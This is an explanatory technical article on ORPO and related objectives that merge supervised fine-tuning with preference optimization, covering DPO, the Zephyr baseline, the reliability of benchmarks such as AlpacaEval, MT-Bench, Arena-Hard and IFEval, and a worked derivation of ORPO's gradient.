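# ORPO and other objectives that merge supervised fine-tuning with preference optimization: their benchmark claims and how well they hold up

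## Two-stage alignment training and the proposal to merge the stages

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) is a method for turning a raw language model into an assistant in a single training run. Developers usually need two runs, one to teach the model to imitate good answers and another to teach it to favour better answers over worse ones. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) proposed a loss function that does both at once, and reported benchmark scores as good as or better than those of models trained in two runs. Other researchers have published losses that also combine the two stages, such as Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT).

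### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a question, it may answer or may just as well add more questions, since both are plausible continuations.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

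L_SFT = −log π(y|x) = −( log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … )

Here π is the model in training and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to the whole answer y after the prompt x. The sum has one term per token. Minimising the loss raises the probability of each token of the good answer, given everything before it.

### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected answer y_l (l for "loser"). A person or another language model picks the winner. These judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, because judging two texts takes less skill than writing a good one.

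The older way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to predict the labellers' preferences. The language model then generates new answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains it to produce answers with a high predicted reward, while penalising it for moving far from the SFT model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the reward model and the fresh answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the stored pairs with this loss:

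L_DPO = −log σ( β·log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β·log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The new symbols are:

- π_ref, the reference model: a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model, from which training also starts;
- β, a positive number that scales the comparison and controls how far the model may move from the reference;
- σ, the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

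Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. At the start the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the difference inside σ becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it also falls when both answers become less likely, provided the log-probability of the rejected one falls further. The SFT loss falls only when the good answer itself becomes more likely.

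Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the RLHF objective. The model that best balances reward against drift from the reference model gives each answer the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels and the DPO loss remains. Its gradient raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

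SFT followed by preference optimization is still the usual order. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe it as the standard pipeline.

### Zephyr and its data

Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters from Hugging Face, is a well-documented product of this pipeline and the two-stage model that Hong and colleagues compared with ORPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open base model. They ran SFT for one epoch (one pass through the data) on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset, then DPO for three epochs on pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with β at 0.1. The peak learning rate for DPO was one-fortieth of the rate for SFT.

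Tunstall and colleagues found that performance depended on the length of each stage. After one epoch of DPO, the model already ranked its training pairs perfectly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its chat scores were best after three. When they ran SFT for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse. The strength of a two-stage baseline therefore depends on its settings, and so does the result of any comparison with a one-stage method.

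*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) introduced UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues generated by GPT-3.5-Turbo. It was meant to cover the range of exchanges a person might have with an assistant. The Zephyr team first trained on the whole set, but the resulting model made capitalisation errors and prefaced even advice on cleaning a car with remarks about having no personal experiences. The team therefore corrected the capitalisation and filtered the set to 200,000 dialogues.

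UltraFeedback contains 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from language models. GPT-4 rated every answer on criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. To turn the ratings into pairs, Tunstall and colleagues labeled the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They picked at random instead of always taking the worst answer because they wanted variety and a harder task.

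No person judged these pairs. *UltraFeedback* (2023) offers indirect support for the labels, because a reward model trained only on this dataset beat earlier open-source reward models by more than 6.3 per cent in average accuracy on benchmarks of human preference. The two answers in a pair can still differ only slightly. Bhatia and colleagues studied the stances that models take on topics such as immigration and found that SFT largely set these stances, while preference training on UltraFeedback barely changed them. They attributed this to the chosen and rejected answers expressing nearly the same values.

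Argilla, a data company, made a cleaned version of the dataset by removing prompts that had leaked in from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, according to Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*. Hong and colleagues trained one of their two Mistral models on the original pairs and the other on the cleaned set. Neither model was trained on UltraChat, so they differ from Zephyr in their training data as well as in the number of stages. Hong and colleagues gave the size of Zephyr's SFT set as 20,000 dialogues in the first version of their paper and corrected it to 200,000 in the conference version.

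### Why developers put SFT first

Part of the reason is that DPO's loss measures change against a reference model, and its derivation assumes that the answers in the preference pairs came from that model. When no SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch. Zephyr does not meet this assumption, because the UltraFeedback answers came from other models.

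The experimental evidence is stronger. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways and tested the resulting models on two chat benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, it compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
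|---|---|---|
| DPO on the base model, no SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

DPO without SFT failed badly. The sample answers suggest that much of the failure was in formatting. Asked a riddle about a race, the model answered correctly but then kept printing the markers that separate the speakers' turns. The table also shows that another epoch of SFT, on the best UltraFeedback answers, did not help. Scores improved when training also used the rejected answers, although after one epoch of DPO the gain is clear only on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval difference of 0.42 points is well within the margin of error.

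Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied the same failure across four tasks and several sizes of Llama and Qwen models, and called it a cold-start problem. It was worst in mathematics. Base models often answered maths problems with a bare number or phrase, and DPO penalises moving far from the reference model, so the step-by-step format in the training pairs was hard to reach. Lowering β, which relaxes that penalty, helped a little. Using less than 10 per cent of the data budget for SFT before DPO helped much more, with gains of 15 to 20 per cent on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On style, the larger models did improve with DPO alone, given enough data.

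Small amounts of SFT are also effective in general chat. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on varying fractions of UltraChat before preference training. With about 10 per cent of the dialogues, some 20,000, the model reached at least 95 per cent of the score it achieved with the full set.

These experiments show that a model has to learn the format and register of an answer before or while it learns preferences. They leave open whether this requires a separate training run, and ORPO attempts to do both in one.

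### The observation behind ORPO

Hong and colleagues began with a small experiment on SFT itself. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a base model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues built that dataset at Anthropic and described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Each item holds a prompt and two model answers, from which a crowdworker chose the more helpful or the more harmless one. Workers made the two kinds of judgement separately, and for harmlessness they wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour (*Constitutional AI*, 2022).

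Hong and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in each pair during training. Both rose, and the rejected answers were sometimes more probable, although the model never trained on them. This can happen because the SFT loss raises the probability of the chosen answer's tokens and has no term for the rejected answer, so whatever the two have in common becomes more likely in both.

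The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the rise in the rejected answers' probability is not necessarily a fault. Two answers to the same message share most of their vocabulary and tone, so a model learning to hold a conversation should assign both a higher probability than before. The gap between the two probabilities matters more, and SFT does nothing to widen it. But DPO as a second stage already does, so the experiment supports using the rejected answers at some point in training and is weaker evidence about when to use them.

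Hong and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the penalty belongs inside SFT. Unlikelihood training had already added a penalty on unwanted tokens to the ordinary loss, for instance to stop a model from repeating itself. When Hong and colleagues repeated the OPT-350M run with ORPO, the log-probability of the rejected answers fell, while that of the chosen answers rose about as much as under plain SFT.

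### The proposal, and three procedures that share its name

In a merged objective, the developer takes a base model and a set of preference pairs and trains once, with a loss of this form:

L = L_SFT(x, y_w) + λ·L_pref(x, y_w, y_l)

The SFT term trains the model to produce the chosen answer. The preference term, L_pref, penalises the model for assigning too high a likelihood to the rejected answer relative to the chosen one, and λ weights that penalty. In ORPO, the preference term compares the odds of the two answers, and training uses no reference model or earlier SFT run. Hong and colleagues argue that a minor penalty is enough because the SFT term accounts for most of what the model learns.

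Phrases such as "trained with ORPO" or "SFT plus preference loss" can describe three different procedures:

| Procedure | Starting point | Loss | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged objective | Base model | SFT term plus λ × preference term | None |
| The same loss after SFT | SFT model | SFT term plus λ × preference term | None |
| DPO with an added SFT term | SFT model | DPO loss plus a weighted SFT term | Frozen SFT model |

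A merged objective such as ORPO removes a stage only when it is applied to a model that has not already had SFT. Running ORPO after SFT is still a two-stage pipeline. DPO with an added SFT term is also a second stage; the added term keeps the chosen answer from losing probability while DPO widens the gap between it and the rejected answer. Good results from either method would be evidence for combining the two kinds of loss, but would not show whether the earlier SFT run could be skipped.

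Gorbatovski and colleagues vary the starting point and the loss separately in their experiments. They trained ORPO from the base model and from an SFT model, and from the SFT model they also tried the preference term without the SFT term (an alignment-only loss). They also warn that some code libraries call the weight λ "beta", although β in DPO has a different role, which is to scale the score inside the loss.

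The claim for ORPO is about training a base model with the merged objective, and it raises two questions. Does one run with such a loss produce as good a model as SFT followed by preference optimization, given the same base model and comparable data? Have groups other than the inventors obtained the same result?

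## What AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and IFEval can show

Hong and colleagues supported their claim for ORPO with scores on the public benchmarks AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and IFEval. Later comparisons add Arena-Hard. A program checks the answers on IFEval, and a language model judges them on the other three.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 instructions | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Win rate |
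| AlpacaEval 2 | The same 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled (LC) |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | None | GPT-4 | Mean grade, 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 user prompts | GPT-4 (version 0314) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| IFEval | 541 prompts with checkable constraints | None | A program | Four accuracy figures |

### AlpacaEval

The 805 instructions come from five older collections, including HH-RLHF. Most are short: the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, gives a mean length of 165 characters. PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the project's own documentation page, describes the scoring for version 1:

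1. The tested model answers every instruction. The opponent's answers are already on file.
2. The tool puts the two answers to each instruction in random order, because judge models tend to favour the one they read first.
3. GPT-4 ranks the two answers, with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero.
4. The tool averages the 805 verdicts. Two identical answers count as half a win each.

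Version 2 of AlpacaEval keeps the same instructions but uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the opponent. Instead of a plain verdict, it records the probability the judge assigns to each answer being better, so a narrow preference might count as 0.55 of a win. The new opponent is much stronger. GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent on version 1 and 23.6 per cent on version 2, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

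AlpacaEval's developers checked the version 1 judge, GPT-4, against people. Four crowdworkers compared the answers to each of about 650 instructions. GPT-4's choice matched the majority's 69.2 per cent of the time, while a single crowdworker agreed with the other three 65.7 per cent of the time. But always picking the longer answer matched the majority 62.2 per cent of the time.

### Length bias and the LC correction

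When one answer was clearly longer, the GPT-4 judge picked it 68 per cent of the time, and the crowdworkers did so 64 per cent of the time. A developer can therefore raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, demonstrated this without any retraining. They told the same models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, and scored the answers on AlpacaEval 2 (all figures are percentages):

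| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | LC: concise | LC: standard | LC: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Preference training can have the same effect as telling a model to give detail. If the chosen answers in the training pairs are longer on average than the rejected ones, the model learns to write longer answers, and its raw win rate rises even if the content is no better.

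The LC win rate is an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the opponent's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With the opponent fixed, the predicted probability that the tested model wins on instruction x is:

q(x) = σ( θ + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + ψ·γₓ )

- θ is the general strength of the model relative to the opponent.
- Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function squeezes the ratio into the range from −1 to 1, so each further increase in length counts for less.
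- φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ measures how much the model's results depend on it.

The tool first estimates the difficulties γₓ in a joint fit over all models on the leaderboard. It then fits θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that a new entry does not change the older scores. Finally, it sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting predictions over the 805 instructions.

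Suppose a hypothetical model has θ = −0.85 and φ = 0.6, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. If we ignore the instruction term, the length term adds 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46, so the raw win rate is σ(−0.39), about 40 per cent. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.85), about 30 per cent.

On real models the correction was sometimes larger. On the March 2024 leaderboard, a Mistral model that Snorkel had trained with DPO wrote answers 28 per cent longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. The correction lowered its win rate from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent. It raised the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent. Open models trained on preferences lost the most places, which Dubois and colleagues considered consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

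The correction also brought the leaderboard's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the leaderboard can rank models of widely different strength, but much weaker evidence that a gap of one or two points between two fine-tuned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model reflects what users would prefer.

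The LC win rate still depends partly on style. Claude 2.1's moved by 12 points in the table above, although part of that may be a real difference in usefulness between brief and detailed answers. The regression corrects only for length, but other features, such as lists, also raise the judge's ratings. The correction can also go too far. When Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters wherever they were not much better than the opponent's, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent but the LC win rate was 12.2 per cent, even with a safeguard against this trick.

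### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities. Every question has a second turn that builds on the first. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the two answers separately, and the score is the mean of the 160 grades. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and the base model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61.

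To check GPT-4's judgements, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with them on 85 per cent of comparisons, and they agreed with each other on 81 per cent. GPT-4's agreement with them was close to 100 per cent when one model was far better than the other, but fell to about 70 per cent when the two were close, as they usually are in comparisons between training methods.

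GPT-4 was fairly resistant to padding in this setting. When the researchers lengthened 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, it rated the padded version higher in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 91.3 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was poor at marking mathematics. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, which fell to 3 of 20 when the researchers added a reference solution to its prompt.

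MT-Bench's main weakness for comparing similar models is that it has only 80 questions, with two grades each. If we assume, for illustration, that single grades have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the mean is 2.5/√160, or 0.20. It is closer to 0.28 if the two grades for each question are strongly correlated. A gap of 0.1 between two models would then be indistinguishable from chance.

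### Arena-Hard

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard to better distinguish models of similar ability. They grouped 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts by topic, had GPT-4 Turbo rate how demanding each prompt was, and drew 500 prompts from the topics with high ratings. Most of the 500 are technical problems.

The judge writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with the opponent's on a five-point scale. It does the comparison twice, with the positions swapped. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 1,000 judgments gives a win rate against the opponent, and repeatedly resampling the judgments gives a confidence interval.

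Li and colleagues tested how many pairs among 20 leading models each benchmark could tell apart, counting a pair only if the models' 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4 per cent of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2 with the LC correction 83.2 per cent, and MT-Bench only 22.6 per cent. Arena-Hard is their own benchmark, but the result for MT-Bench fits its small number of questions.

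A judge can be wrong even when the confidence intervals are narrow. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on difficult pairs of answers. With the Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.57 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

### Gaming and the judge's taste

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that a program returning the same irrelevant text to every prompt could score an LC win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. A high score from a judge model is therefore not sufficient evidence of good answers, and the LC correction does not prevent deliberate manipulation. Nothing suggests that the developers of merged objectives manipulated their scores in this way.

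Training and testing can also reward the same preferences. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 models judge all three benchmarks. A model trained on UltraFeedback therefore learns what GPT-4 rates highly, including any preferences that people don't share. The documentation on PyPI warns that automatic judges may favour models fine-tuned on output from the judge's underlying model. This should not systematically favour ORPO over Zephyr, since both used UltraFeedback, but it can make either look better than a model trained on other data.

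### IFEval

IFEval needs no judge because it tests only instructions that a program can verify. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, defined 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, an answer entirely in JSON format, or no commas. They attached one to three of these to each base prompt, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and checked every prompt by hand. This left 541 prompts.

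IFEval checks each instruction in two ways. The strict check uses the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The loose check also tries removing the asterisks for bold type, the first line, the last line, and every combination of these, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is" from causing a failure, but it can also pass an answer that was over the length limit before a line was removed.

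Each check gives two figures. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all instructions that the model followed. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction, so it is lower. Zhou and colleagues reported these results (in per cent):

| Accuracy figure (2023) | PaLM 2 S | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 43.07 | 76.89 |
| Prompt-level, loose | 46.95 | 79.30 |
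| Instruction-level, strict | 55.76 | 83.57 |
| Instruction-level, loose | 59.11 | 85.37 |

The four figures for PaLM 2 S span 16 points, which is more than most differences between training methods. An "IFEval score" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer says which figure it is. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), for example, uses a fifth number, the average of the four, which would be 51.2 for PaLM 2 S.

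A good IFEval score shows that a model follows explicit constraints on form. The scoring program checks only those constraints, so an answer can pass without being correct or useful. Length and style raise the score only where a constraint happens to reward them.

### How large a difference has to be

A prompt-level score is a proportion, so its sampling error is easy to calculate. For a score of 53 per cent on 541 prompts:

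standard error = √( 0.53 × 0.47 / 541 ) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4.2 points on either side of the score, from 49 to 57 per cent. If two models score near this level and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 3.0 points, so a gap has to reach about 6 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

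This threshold is too strict when both models answer the same prompts, as they do on IFEval. Prompts that both pass or both fail contribute nothing to the gap. If the models differ on 20 per cent of the prompts, the standard error of the gap falls to about 1.9 points and the threshold to a little under 4. Calculating this requires both models' results on every prompt, not just their total scores. Standard errors on AlpacaEval's own leaderboard reach 1.7 points.

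All these errors describe only how much one finished model's score might change if the benchmark had used other prompts of the same kind. A claim about a training method must also account for variation between training runs. A second run with the same data and settings but a different random seed (the number that determines, for instance, the order of the training examples) produces a different model with a different score. If a developer trains only one model with each method, no calculation over prompts can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the particular runs.

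In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B Instruct with four seeds per method. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 0.8 points on IFEval and 0.05 to 0.11 on MT-Bench. Runs may vary more with a merged objective, because ORPO starts from a base model that has much more to learn, whereas this model could already follow instructions and training changed only a small set of added weights. Averaging over seeds also does not reduce the error from the choice of prompts, because every run is tested on the same 541 IFEval prompts.

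### Why scores from different papers rarely match

Even a large gap between two studies' scores can come from how each team ran the benchmark, most visibly from its choice of judge. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral Large won 32.7 per cent of the time with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 28.2 per cent with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5 per cent with itself as judge. The tested models ranked in the same order each time, which supports comparisons within one study, but the percentages cannot be compared between studies. When Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, they cautioned that absolute grades are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge changes. Yao and colleagues ran MT-Bench with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, so their grades are not comparable with those from 2023.

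Scores also depend on the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's message from the assistant's answer. If the evaluator doesn't use the template the model was trained with, the model may fail to stop or may go on to generate a user message, and the judge gives it a lower score because of an error in the test set-up.

Decoding settings determine how the model picks each token. A higher temperature gives more varied answers and more mistakes, and a low limit on answer length cuts some answers short. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference losses, used a temperature of 0.7 and up to 4,096 new tokens for AlpacaEval. Other teams use different settings, and AlpacaEval stores a separate prompt format and decoding settings for each model on its leaderboard.

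The name "AlpacaEval" can refer to different measures. EvalScope runs it against GPT-4 Turbo but reports only the raw win rate. Yao and colleagues report a length-controlled (LC) win rate, but against text-davinci-003. Neither figure is comparable with a standard AlpacaEval 2 LC score.

### Standing in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval 1 no longer distinguishes good models from one another. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct beat text-davinci-003 on 96.0 per cent of the instructions before any further training, and every preference-trained version scored between 95 and 98 per cent.

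AlpacaEval 2 is still used in research on training methods, though its public leaderboard is no longer updated. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary page, dates the last update to 27 December 2024 and says the leaderboard includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, listed the same date for the last change to the code. According to Klu, the toolkit added an option to use GPT-4.1 as judge in August 2025, which produces another set of scores that are not directly comparable with the published ones.

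In their 2026 comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured chat quality mainly with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and reported an error figure beside every score. They acknowledged that they relied on GPT-based judging, and added mathematics tasks with checkable answers.

IFEval has lasted better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used it to test instruction following, and models of the size that Hong and colleagues trained still score well below the maximum. Yao and colleagues' Mistral models scored between 52 and 57 per cent. Several successors are harder or broader. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, which add more varied and complex constraints, and M-IFEval, which covers French, Japanese and Spanish. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that conflict with habits a model acquires in training.

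Researchers now also use program-checked constraints, like those in IFEval, as rewards in reinforcement learning. A high IFEval score in 2026 may therefore reflect direct training on this type of task, so it is a poor standard for judging the scores that developers of merged objectives reported in 2024.

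## What the mathematics of the merged losses implies

The gradient of a merged objective shows how much of each training step goes to imitating the chosen answer and how much to moving away from the rejected one. At the λ that Hong and colleagues used for their Mistral models, almost all of the step goes to imitation.

### ORPO's loss, step by step

Hong and colleagues build the loss in five steps.

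1. Length-normalised likelihood. For an answer of m tokens, log P(y|x) = (1/m)·log π(y|x). P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3125 have a product of 0.125, so P is 0.5.
2. Odds. odds(y|x) = P / (1 − P). A likelihood of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a likelihood of 0.8 gives odds of 4.
3. Odds ratio. OR = odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x). It is above 1 when the model finds the chosen answer more likely per token.
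4. Preference loss. L_OR = −log σ(log OR), which equals log(1 + 1/OR). It falls towards zero as the odds ratio grows.
5. Sum. L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ·L_OR.

The SFT term is also averaged over tokens here, so L_SFT = −log P(y_w|x). If it were summed instead, the SFT loss of a 300-token answer would be 300 times as large, and the preference term would hardly matter.

ORPO computes odds from a length-normalised likelihood, which, as Gorbatovski and colleagues point out, is not a true probability. Hong and colleagues' explanation that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the answer than not therefore doesn't hold. A 300-token answer with a length-normalised likelihood of 0.5 has odds of 1, but the chance of generating exactly that answer is about 10⁻⁹⁰. For probabilities this small, odds and probability are practically equal, so without length normalisation the odds ratio would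 be practically the same as a plain probability ratio.

ORPO also differs from DPO in normalising for length. Its score depends only on the average log-probability per token, while DPO adds up log-ratios over all tokens, so a small difference per token can produce a large DPO score in a long answer.

### The two factors of the gradient

The log-odds are log P − log(1 − P). A small increase ε in log P raises P by P·ε and lowers log(1 − P) by ε·P/(1 − P). The log-odds therefore rise by ε·(1 + P/(1 − P)), which simplifies to ε/(1 − P). The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and at z = log OR this equals −1/(1 + OR). Multiplying the two slopes gives the direction in which the preference term moves the model:

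−∇L_OR = δ·h

δ = 1 / (1 + OR)

h = ∇log P_w / (1 − P_w) − ∇log P_l / (1 − P_l)

P_w and P_l are the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers. Hong and colleagues drop the minus sign at the start of their derivation, so their formula gives the direction of the update, not the gradient of the loss.

The factor δ measures how badly the model ranks the pair. It is 0.9 when the odds ratio is 1/9, 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely, and 0.1 when the odds ratio is 9. Pairs that the model already ranks well contribute little, much as in DPO.

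The factor h raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with each gradient divided by 1 − P. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Hong and colleagues wrote that these denominators amplify the gradient when the likelihood P is low. The conference version correctly changes "low" to "high", since the multiplier 1/(1 − P) is 1.1 at P = 0.1, 2 at P = 0.5 and 10 at P = 0.9.

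This might suggest that the push on the chosen answer grows without limit as the model becomes confident. It does not, because δ shrinks at the same time. Multiplying the factors out gives these weights on the two gradients:

- chosen answer: P_l / D
- rejected answer: P_l·(1 − P_w) / ( D·(1 − P_l) )

where D = P_w·(1 − P_l) + P_l·(1 − P_w). If the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.4, the weights are 0.80 and 0.67. If the chosen answer's likelihood rises to 0.9, they become 0.69 and 0.11. The push on the chosen answer hardly changes, while the push on the rejected one almost disappears. When the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, the rejected answer has the larger weight.

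### A worked example

Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, and λ is 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for their Mistral models.

- The odds are 1 and 0.667, so the odds ratio is 1.5.
- The SFT loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693.
- The odds-ratio loss is log(1 + 1/1.5) = 0.511, which adds 0.051 to the total after multiplication by λ.
- δ is 1/2.5 = 0.4, so the preference term's weights are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.667.

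The SFT term contributes a weight of 1 on the chosen answer. The whole update is therefore:

−∇L_ORPO = 1.08·∇log P_w − 0.067·∇log P_l

The weight on the chosen answer is 1.08, which is 16 times the weight on the rejected one, and only 0.08 of it comes from the preference term. In DPO the two weights are equal. The next table repeats the calculation with λ = 1, and with likelihoods near 0.1 in the same ratio.

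| P chosen / rejected | λ | SFT loss | Odds-ratio loss | Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.08 | −0.067 |
| 0.5 / 0.4 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.80 | −0.667 |
| 0.1 / 0.08 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.578 | 1.05 | −0.048 |
| 0.1 / 0.08 | 1 | 2.303 | 0.578 | 1.49 | −0.477 |

The axes of Hong and colleagues' training plots run from average log-probabilities of about −2.5 to −0.9, which correspond to likelihoods of 0.08 to 0.41. The lower rows are therefore realistic for a model early in training, and the upper rows are just above this range.

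With λ at 0.1, a training step is mostly SFT by weight at either level of likelihood, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' description of the penalty as minor. But the effect of a step also depends on the size of the two gradients and on how far they point in the same direction.

### What λ does to the two likelihoods

The two answers in a pair share many words, so a step that raises the likelihood of one usually raises the likelihood of the other. Let c be the overlap of the two gradients, defined as their inner product divided by the squared length of the rejected answer's gradient. With the weights from the example, one small step changes the log-likelihood of the rejected answer in proportion to 1.08·c − 0.067, so that answer becomes less likely only if c is below 0.06. The threshold rises to 0.24 for λ = 0.5 and 0.37 for λ = 1.

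Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with these three values and tracked the average log-probabilities:

| λ | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall, and stayed close to the chosen ones |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further |

The overlap calculation fits the first two rows but does not explain why the chosen answers became less likely at λ = 1. Within a single pair, that drop would require the rejected answer's gradient to be at least 2.7 times as long as the chosen one's. Interference between pairs could also be the cause, since making one prompt's rejected answer less likely can also make similar wording in another prompt's chosen answer less likely. In the OPT-350M run, which also used λ = 1, the chosen answers became more likely.

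That OPT run is Hong and colleagues' evidence that ORPO makes unwanted answers less likely. They trained the released Mistral models with λ = 0.1, the setting at which the rejected answers' likelihood did not fall. Those models could still have learned from ORPO to prefer the chosen answers, because preference depends on the difference between the likelihoods. But it is misleading to say they learned to suppress the rejected answers.

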